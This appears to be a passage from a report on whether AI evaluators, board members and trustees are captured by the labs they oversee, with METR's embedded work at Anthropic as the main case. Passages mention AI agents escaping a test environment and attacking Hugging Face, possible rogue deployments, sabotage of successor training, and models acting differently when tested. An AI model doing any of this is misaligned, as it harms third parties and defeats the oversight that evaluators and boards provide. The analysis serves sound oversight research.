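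Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked a policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss spent 40 minutes trying to change her mind. She said that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted the finding, but she would not alter it herself. A week later, seven months into the job, she was dismissed by the New York Fed. She sued, claiming retaliation. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on its merits, because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under. The New York Fed says it dismissed her only because of her performance, and it categorically rejects the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive.

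Silva tried to do what an overseer worried about bias should do, telling his team about two experiences from 2008 that had influenced his thinking so that they could push back. One was the moment when the financial system seemed close to collapse and nobody in the room knew how to respond. The other was his disappointment when Goldman's executives initially balked at helping to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Both were dramatic and easy to remember, but Beim attributed deference partly to something much less memorable, the ordinary wish to get on with people one sees every day.

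The New York Fed tries to move examiners every few years to prevent this. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that rotation helps, because they concluded that time at the agency did not affect how strongly supervisors identified with the sector. But one of their regressions linked longer service with slightly stronger identification. They also surveyed supervisors only once, which is a poor way to find out how people change.

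Bank examiners have protections that outside AI evaluators lack. The law requires banks to give the New York Fed the information it requests, and Segarra's salary came from the New York Fed, not Goldman. AI evaluators usually work by invitation, sometimes at the lab's expense, and even government institutes rely on labs for early access. An evaluator who annoys a lab may therefore lose the access she needs to do her work, while a bank examiner in the same position may find the bank's employees less helpful.

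The examiners cared about goodwill even though they had legal powers. In NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, the reporter Jake Bernstein said that they saw the banks' staff every day and could get information more easily by being friendly. An AI evaluator, who cannot compel a lab to answer, would have more reason to worry about discouraging disclosure. That also makes it harder to tell sensible tact from capture. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes a different problem at another bank, where examiners complained that they could not do their jobs and some asked for transfers.

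AI evaluators do have one advantage in that they often publish. Regulations keep the New York Fed's deliberations confidential, so outsiders could not compare what its examiners found with what they finally reported. Publication gives outsiders a better chance of making that comparison, if the lab lets the evaluator include enough of the evidence.

### Fewer decisions and less feedback

Doctors often prescribe from habit, so a reminder from a sales representative can affect a choice that the doctor barely thinks about. An evaluator's report gets more thought, so an influence on any one report is less likely to go unnoticed. But evaluators write far fewer reports than doctors write prescriptions, which makes a gradual change harder to see. As an invented example, an evaluator might once have judged half of all safeguards inadequate and now judge only 30% inadequate, though their quality hasn't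 changed. In ten reports, she would go from judging about five safeguards inadequate to about three. An evaluator whose standards had not changed would still judge three or fewer inadequate about 17% of the time, by chance. Over a thousand prescriptions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a change of the same size.

The right answer is also less clear in AI oversight. A doctor who gives denosumab to the wrong patients violates a guideline, but there is no agreed number of failures in 200 attempts at which a model's safeguards become inadequate. The evaluator has to decide whether a failure is serious, whether an attacker could repeat it and whether another safeguard would stop it. Each decision leaves more room for motivated reasoning, which makes unnoticed influence more likely. In Murrie's experiment, too, which side hired the experts had less effect on the more structured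 assessment. Some questions in AI oversight do have clear answers, such as whether a lab ran a test it had promised to run, and a tie should affect those answers less.

Slow or missing feedback makes unnoticed influence likely in both medicine and AI oversight, and probably somewhat more so in AI oversight. Kempf could measure the accuracy of ratings at Moody's because a separate team adjusted them after the original analyst had issued them, and investors eventually found out which securities lost money. By contrast, nobody may ever learn that an AI evaluator was too lenient, because a dangerous model might cause no visible harm, or the lab might fix the fault first. Users sometimes break a model's safeguards within days of its release, which gives the evaluator quick feedback on them, but she may get none on rarer and more serious dangers until it is too late. Doctors do not get much better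 feedback on the choice between two similar drugs, since they never see how the same patient would have done on the other one.

Some AI overseers face more public scrutiny than doctors do. Journalists, researchers and rival labs read published evaluations, whereas few outsiders look at an individual doctor's prescriptions. Review inside an organisation can be much weaker. Supervisors at the patent office must check every examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann call this mostly a "rubber stamp", because the supervisors are busy and rejecting work slows their unit down. Publicity does not always change behaviour either. When deHaan and colleagues compared enforcement cases that attracted much media attention with those that did not, they found no difference in outcomes. Scrutiny should make unnoticed influence less likely where an evaluator publishes her methods and evidence, but it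 does little for a trustee's vote or a policy adviser's private conversation, which outsiders rarely see.

### Overseers who fear the technology

Many people who evaluate AI models or advise on AI policy chose the work because they fear what the technology could do, whereas people don't usually become doctors because they are worried about drug companies. That fear ought to make evaluators and advisers more suspicious of what labs tell them, and so less likely to drift towards a lab's view without noticing.

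The protection is incomplete, because someone can fear an industry and still favour one company in it. An evaluator might be lenient with a lab because she thinks that AI development is dangerous, that this lab is more careful than its rivals, and that harsh findings about it would help the reckless ones. Among the Dutch supervisors, those who identified more with their profession also tended to identify more with the financial sector (a correlation of 0.40), so the same person can be committed to oversight and sympathetic to the industry.

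Concern can also bias an overseer towards alarm. This bias has the same structure as capture, but falls outside the definition used here because it shifts her judgment away from the lab's interests. A foundation that funds research on AI dangers may be more willing to renew a grant that keeps finding them. Colleagues who share her fears may praise a frightening result and check a reassuring one for errors. If she has publicly predicted that a model will be dangerous, a clean result is embarrassing.

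Selective retesting can produce false alarms as well as false passes. Suppose a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each run of a test by bad luck. An evaluator who accepts every failure, but repeats each pass up to two more times because she suspects the test was too easy, will wrongly fail about 27% of safe models. She may not notice any bias, because looking hard for flaws is her job. Retesting is legitimate if she reports every run, but a reader who sees only the failure will think the model is worse than it is.

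In the experiments on bias, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both showed it, so there is no reason to expect overseers to be biased only in a lab's favour. An overseer who is biased towards alarm may even find it easier to feel independent, because she finds no wish to please the lab in herself and takes the lab's irritation as further proof of her independence. An outsider cannot tell from Segarra's refusal to change her finding whether the finding was right, since an independent examiner and an excessively severe one could both feel unable to give way.

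An overseer can be tough without being accurate. deHaan and colleagues showed that some lawyers obtained higher damages, but could not show that the companies deserved to pay them. A lab could reasonably object if people treated an evaluator funded by its critics as neutral and one funded by the lab as suspect. Nobody knows how strong each influence is on a particular overseer, so we can't assume that opposing influences cancel out. None of the studies of other professions measures how common alarm bias is in AI oversight, or whether it outweighs bias towards the labs.

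### Which findings transfer

The medical finding that applies best to AI oversight is that ties can shift experts' decisions in their ordinary work. Patent examiners and credit analysts also favoured future employers, in real decisions that affected other people. AI overseers who hope to work for a lab are in a similar enough position that they should have to explain why they would be different.

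The medical studies do not show how large the effect would be in AI oversight. A 5% rise in prescribing cannot be converted into a number of softened findings, and the effect of a meal is weak evidence about the effect of access to a lab's models. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because the prospect of a job can make people stricter or more accurate.

AI overseers plausibly would not notice such a shift, because their decisions are ambiguous, they get poor feedback, and friendly contact is hard to recognise as an influence. But the patent, credit and SEC studies did not measure what people believed about themselves, so the evidence on awareness comes mainly from doctors and experiments. It is also plausible, but not established, that a long stay inside a lab gradually loosens an evaluator's standards. The New York Fed's experience supports this, but it is only one case, and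 the New York Fed disputes the most serious allegations.

The fourth step therefore holds in a limited form. AI overseers have some of the same kinds of ties that have shifted other professionals' judgment, and feeling independent is not a good enough reason to think they are exceptions.

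## Outside evaluators working with AI labs

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that investigates whether the developers of advanced AI agents could lose control of them. It is a useful case for studying an overseer's ties because it has described many of its own, and two critics have recently described others. METR takes no money from AI labs, but it needs their models, data and goodwill.

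### Who may publish and who may redact

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and called on other labs to do the same. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. A month later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower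 rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop tools for understanding AI models. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's earlier arrangements gave the labs more control:

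| Arrangement | Could the lab stop publication? | What could the lab remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Some METR evaluations before 2026 | Yes, METR had to submit the report for approval | Anything it would not approve |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information | Non-public information about itself |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | No | Non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had removed it and whether a finding depended on it |
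| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

METR gained more rights to publish as it worked more closely with the labs, so an evaluator can work closely with a lab without losing its formal independence. But evaluators who are free to publish harsh criticism can still convince themselves not to write it.

Evaluators disagree about payment. METR is funded by donations. Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to develop into a mature industry. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting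 company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

A fixed fee gives an evaluator no reason to prefer one result, except that she may want another contract. Refusing the fee removes that reason but not others. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment were paid the same whichever side they worked for, and still tended to favour that side. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR avoids financial dependence by refusing money from labs, but any team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its permission depends on it operationally.

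### METR's account of its own judgment

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down.

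The report also contains an unusually frank account of how METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its work:

- METR let any company leave without public notice, at any point before the company had approved the release of its information.
- It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims disappeared without a note, because METR did not consider them important enough to its conclusions.
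- It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR adds that it still stands by its claims and conclusions. An evaluator can learn only some of this by examining itself.

The silent exit is the easiest to know about. METR's staff chose it deliberately, for a reason they could discuss at the time, and their emails and draft agreements would presumably confirm it. It also has a clear effect on readers, who cannot tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot and dropped out.

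METR can know less about its bar for redactions. It can count how many it challenged, but it calls the bar "relatively high", and a bar can only be high relative to another one. The relevant comparison is the bar METR would have set for a company whose cooperation it did not need. Nobody observed that bar, just as nobody observes what the evaluator in the earlier example would have written as a stranger.

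The unflattering claims that METR cut are even harder to judge. METR remembers why it cut them, and the reason it gives is a good one, since a careful author with no ties would also cut weak and irrelevant claims. The question is whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that flattered a company. Someone who asks "must I believe this?" of an unflattering claim and "may I believe this?" of a flattering one will feel careful both times, so METR's memory is unlikely to reveal a double standard. The drafts would be better evidence. If an outsider read them and found that METR had cut 12 of 20 weak unflattering claims but only 5 of 20 weak flattering ones, METR would need to explain the difference. If the numbers were similar, its account would be much more credible than it is now.

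By "We stand by our claims", METR's staff may mean that they still believe the claims, which they can know by introspection, or that the evidence supports them, which somebody else with the evidence could check. They may also mean that they would have reached the same conclusions if METR had not needed the companies' goodwill, but introspection cannot establish that, and METR does not say it explicitly. A report can also mislead by omission even if the evidence supports every claim in it.

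An admission of influence is usually better evidence than a claim of independence, but METR admitted to concessions it made knowingly in return for access. Whether or not they were wise, these concessions aren't cognitive capture, and METR can undo them. METR has said that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. However, an evaluator who has listed the concessions she knows about may wrongly assume the list is complete.

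METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the same limit on a smaller scale. METR's Lucas Sato told readers that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR could confirm that nothing else had changed by comparing the drafts from before and after OpenAI's review, but it could not tell from this comparison whether the first draft was milder because its authors knew OpenAI would read it. Sato also pointed out that METR had not intended the report as a robust form of oversight.

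Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in older online comments that many researchers and lab employees, Barnes included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs beyond a small circle. Barnes attributed this to confidentiality agreements, the wish to be a neutral expert rather than a campaigner, and the labs' informal power. Labs could use that power in ways that ranged from being a little less keen to collaborate to making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

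An evaluator would probably notice the first two causes, because a legal threat or a cooler reply to an email is unpleasant. The third is harder to notice because restraint feels like professionalism to the person exercising it, and often it is. Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, sold all shares in the company to limit any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. The sale removed a visible financial tie, but an evaluator has no comparable way to remove a habit of restraint.

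### The reasonable person test

METR says it tries to remove conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Under its policy, staff decide which conflicts matter by first writing down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment and what those people contributed. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the result materially less if METR published all of this.

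Much of this is sensible. Staff have to write down facts, such as a shareholding or a former job, which are easier to check than motives. They also have to take an outsider's view, so the test does not depend on whether anyone feels biased. Auditors would call this a test of independence in appearance.

But METR both asks and answers the question. Its staff have to imagine the reasonable person, and those who have spent years among AI researchers may imagine someone who shares their sense of what is normal. In the Japanese survey, far fewer doctors than members of the public thought that drug companies' meals influenced prescribing, so a doctor guessing what a reasonable patient would think of the meals could easily have been wrong.

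METR could ask real outsiders instead. It could show half of a group of readers an assessment on its own and the other half the same assessment with the full conflict statement, then compare how much each half trusted it. The policy's question is about outsiders' trust, so the readers' responses would answer it better than METR's guess. However, the readers might be too suspicious or not suspicious enough, and the test would measure how METR appears to them rather than how accurate it is.

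The test's wording also limits what it can detect, because it covers only conflicts of interest among the staff working on a particular assessment. If none of them has a conflict but their organisation depends on a lab for access, or shares funders with it, they have nothing to record.

### What METR disclosed in November 2026

METR's largest assessment of a single lab appeared on November 5. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

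Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic also gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data from training, and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing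 what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and told readers they would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

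A redaction takes away much of the advantage that AI evaluators have over bank examiners, whose deliberations stay confidential, even though it is not evidence of capture. A stranger can't read most of the evidence here, whereas in the earlier example a stranger could have checked whether the lab's logs justified the evaluator's milder finding.

METR's staff seem to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The private data probably persuaded them. Months of conversation with people who believed in the acceleration could also have had some effect, and METR's staff would find it hard to separate the two influences.

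Outsiders can check part of METR's case for an acceleration. METR fitted a trend to a composite of many benchmark scores and found that it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty in the scores gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing an assumption about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. The published evidence alone is therefore consistent with either hardly any acceleration or a great deal, and METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

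Redactions made in good faith can also bias a report. Information about why research is speeding up would help a rival, so a lab that removes only commercially useful details may remove much of the best evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than its public one. Someone who distrusts METR could just as easily suspect that the hidden evidence is weaker, and the public text doesn't show which of them is right.

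### Free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from labs. Labs charge their customers for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so free ones are a gift of computing.

Some of the free tokens are hard to avoid, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it and it would be strange for a lab to charge for its own inspection. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, where they replace something it would otherwise have to buy. If a lab stopped supplying them, METR's other work would become more expensive.

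SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot call itself independent while accepting tokens worth millions of dollars, even though it refuses cash. METR's page does not give the tokens' value, so "millions" is Gyges's estimate, though it may well be right. The value matters less than it seems to, because doctors' prescribing shifted after meals costing under $20, and an evaluator with plenty of donated money might hardly notice losing a large token allowance. It would be more useful to know how much of METR's research would stop if one lab withdrew its tokens.

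### Funders, colleagues and friends

The critics' main argument is about the people and foundations around the evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that is also responsible for the AEF-1 evaluation standard. The Forum had published an open letter saying that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across its members. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, for a university research centre and for Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations to AI safety.

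Bak-Coleman also argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies give to the charities that fund the evaluators. Many of these charities are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators' money came from a charity endowed by oil investors, and suggests that, by METR's own reasonable person test, they would trust the evaluators less.

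The oil comparison is a fair test of whether METR looks independent, and METR would probably struggle to pass it with many readers, but it is much weaker evidence about METR's actual judgment. An investor's interest can affect an evaluator's wording only through a foundation and then a grant decision, and its influence could weaken at each stage. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A funder with shares in Anthropic might gain from a mild report, but many of these foundations give money because they fear AI, and they might prefer an alarming one. Bak-Coleman, who regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, does not say which way the evaluators lean. A former lab employee may likewise be loyal to the lab or be its best-informed critic.

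SE Gyges links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is the largest source of grants for nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. It funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was once part of. Gyges also writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

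METR's own statements confirm some of this but don't settle the rest. METR did begin inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. Its published list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor RAND, but the list ends with "many others". It does name the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Even if the $10 million was part of that, it would be about a seventh of the total, and METR has enough donors that it could afford to lose one.

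Gyges also cites a report in which METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges suggests that METR could hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

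Close friendships between METR staff and people at Anthropic most resemble the ties Kwak described at the bank regulators. METR's disclosure of these friendships does not remove them, and it does not show whether the staff who have them judged Anthropic. METR should be able to say, because it asks staff to record who contributed what.

Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, six of them embedded at Anthropic. Barnes once acknowledged that METR was short of capacity, but thought labs' reluctance to share access and information held back evaluation more. Size also affects independence, because a team that can check only a small part of what a lab does has to rely on the lab's staff to suggest which part.

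The other objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A right to publish means less if the evaluator expects to lose access after using it. This risk can influence METR's staff even if Anthropic never makes a threat, because they can see it for themselves.

Gyges concludes that the word "capture" does not apply, because METR was never independent. If that is right, Anthropic would have chosen an evaluator that already shared its views, and no one will find a moment when METR's standards slipped. Comparing METR's later reports with its earlier ones could not reveal those shared views, but comparing them with work by people outside their circle might.

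### Harsh findings

METR has criticised the labs it depends on. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such surveys. In October, staff in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The same caution is reasonable when METR's staff report on themselves.

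In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy, AI seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

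A thoroughly captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish either review. The reviews rule out the simplest version of the critics' charge, that METR just vouches for its friends. But they can't show that METR is as critical as it would be without its ties, because an evaluator that softened one finding in twenty would still publish plenty of harsh ones.

The threshold finding is also less damaging to Anthropic than it first appears. Amodei had argued publicly in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. A report that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research supports that argument and gives customers and investors evidence that Anthropic's technology is powerful. Anthropic's private estimate was already close to METR's. A finding that the models posed a serious danger would have hurt Anthropic most, but METR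 and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, and they may have agreed because it really was.

In March and October 2026, METR reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. This work is valuable, and it embarrasses the labs, but a lab can fix a vulnerability and welcome the report. An evaluator's independence gets a better test when its finding is one the lab has a strong reason to resist, such as that the lab broke a safety commitment or should delay a profitable model.

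### The case for closeness

Evaluators have good reasons for wanting to be inside. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and until recently an evaluator would typically receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out what such tests miss:

1. Some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before the release. A model might start a rogue deployment inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor.
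2. Many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how its staff respond to a warning.
3. Models may recognise that someone is testing them and behave differently, so evaluators need to study them more deeply than a test of outward behaviour allows.

Apollo's example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident originated much earlier in development than any test of the finished model could have reached. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the first two points are still convincing. Even a fully independent outsider can't know how a lab responds to an alarm that the outsider never hears about.

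METR's work at Anthropic supports Apollo's case. People who read only the public version of Anthropic's August report would have learned that the speed-up was below two, but not how close to two it was or how unsure Anthropic had been. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders did not have that date for models Anthropic never released.

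Whether better information is worth some bias can depend on how unsafe the model is. Suppose evaluators score a model's safety from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. An outsider is unbiased but has little information, so her scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 15 points. An embedded evaluator knows far more, so her standard deviation is only 5 points, but her friendships at the lab add 8 points to every score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the outsider would pass a very unsafe model with a true score of 30 about 9% of the time, and the embedded evaluator would pass it less than 1% of the time. For a model with a true score of 40, the outsider's pass rate would be about 25% and the embedded evaluator's about 34%.

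With these made-up figures, an embedded evaluator is better at catching a plainly dangerous model, but a distant one is better near the pass mark, where the lab and its critics are most likely to disagree. A smaller bias would make the embedded evaluator better in both cases, and nobody has measured how large the bias is. Averaging the scores of several distant evaluators would give a more reliable result if their mistakes are unrelated, but would help much less if they all make the same mistake because they lack the same logs.

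An evaluator can get a lab's information without working in its offices, so the choice is less stark than in the example. Brinsa writes that METR based its November assessment on records and interviews, and that it neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could have supplied most of that to evaluators in another building by sending documents and arranging video calls, which are less likely to lead to friendships with researchers than a year of working beside them.

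Evaluators who were not embedded would miss some information. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to follow decisions as the company makes them and to find its blind spots, which by definition are missing from the documents it would think to send. An evaluator learns through casual conversation that a second filter exists, and therefore that there are logs to ask for. Examiners at the New York Fed valued friendly relations with the banks for much the same reason.

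An evaluator could split the work between two teams. The first would work inside the lab, talk to everyone and collect the evidence. The second, whose members have no friends at the lab and no prospect of a job there, would read the same evidence elsewhere and write its verdict before seeing the first team's. The lab would have to trust more people with its secrets. The second team would also misread some things that the first could have explained, and it would see only the evidence that the first had thought to collect.

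## Board members, trustees and policy advisers

Some board members can stop a lab from releasing a model, whereas outside evaluators can only report that it is dangerous. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release, and at Anthropic, a group of trustees appoints a majority of the board. Most of these overseers have other jobs, and they get most of their information about the lab from the managers they oversee.

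### OpenAI's two boards

Since its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company that the Foundation controls, OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its board fills its own vacancies.

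The critical review *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) reports that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who serves only the Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also sets out this requirement.

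Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano has also joined. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' profits, only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

Kolter declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He also said the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring. That might mean the company respects the committee,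 or the committee asks only for delays the company will accept. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know which delays the committee considered and decided against.

OpenAI's outside directors received nothing in 2023 and about $53,000 to $144,000 each in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Organisations related to the nonprofit paid these fees, not the nonprofit itself. The filings do not cover shareholdings.

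For directors who run large companies, a fee of this size is probably a weaker tie than their business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano arrived had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, another major customer, and Inside Philanthropy lists him on the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* says that D'Angelo and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also hold shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

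These ties could affect a director's judgment in different ways. A customer may want better models sooner but also suffers if they are unreliable. An investor in a supplier gains whenever OpenAI buys more chips, and a decision to slow development could reduce those purchases. Neither kind of tie shows how a director has voted.

The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the board decides who qualifies. The directors therefore vouch for one another, and colleagues who see one another as reasonable may all miss the same bias. Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI complies on a narrow definition, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. It calls for OpenAI to publish the standard the board uses and the names of the directors who meet it.

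Staff of two advocacy groups wrote Not For Private Gain's report, and they consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. But the OpenAI Foundation says the attorneys general's year-long review helped strengthen its governance, and that Christiano has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

### What the safety committee gets to hear

Kolter may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. He must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. Managers prepare most of the information that he and the directors receive. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the annual training on how to serve on two boards. The California Attorney General also relied solely on information from OpenAI when deciding not to object to the restructuring.

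The Hugging Face incident shows how this can fail. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

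Managers could not have told the committee about an attack they had not noticed, and staff might not have passed on a warning they considered minor. Even completely independent directors would have been just as uninformed. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight, so the committee may have to rely on the company's staff to explain its mistakes.

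This dependence can also lead to cognitive capture. A manager describing an incident to the board has to choose a word for it, such as "escape" or "misconfiguration", and directors with no other account will probably adopt it. They would need a second source to notice that the incident could be described in other ways.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It later said that they do so in consultation with the company. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic but reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A trustee who wants to keep that income needs the other trustees to grant another term. The structure therefore protects trustees better from shareholder pressure than from the wish to get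 along with one another.

The Trust can appoint and remove directors and receives advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Unlike the powers of OpenAI's safety committee, these do not include halting a release. The trustees could replace directors who approved a dangerous release, but perhaps not in time to prevent it. Anthropic designed the Trust mainly for extreme events and never expected it to intervene in everyday decisions.

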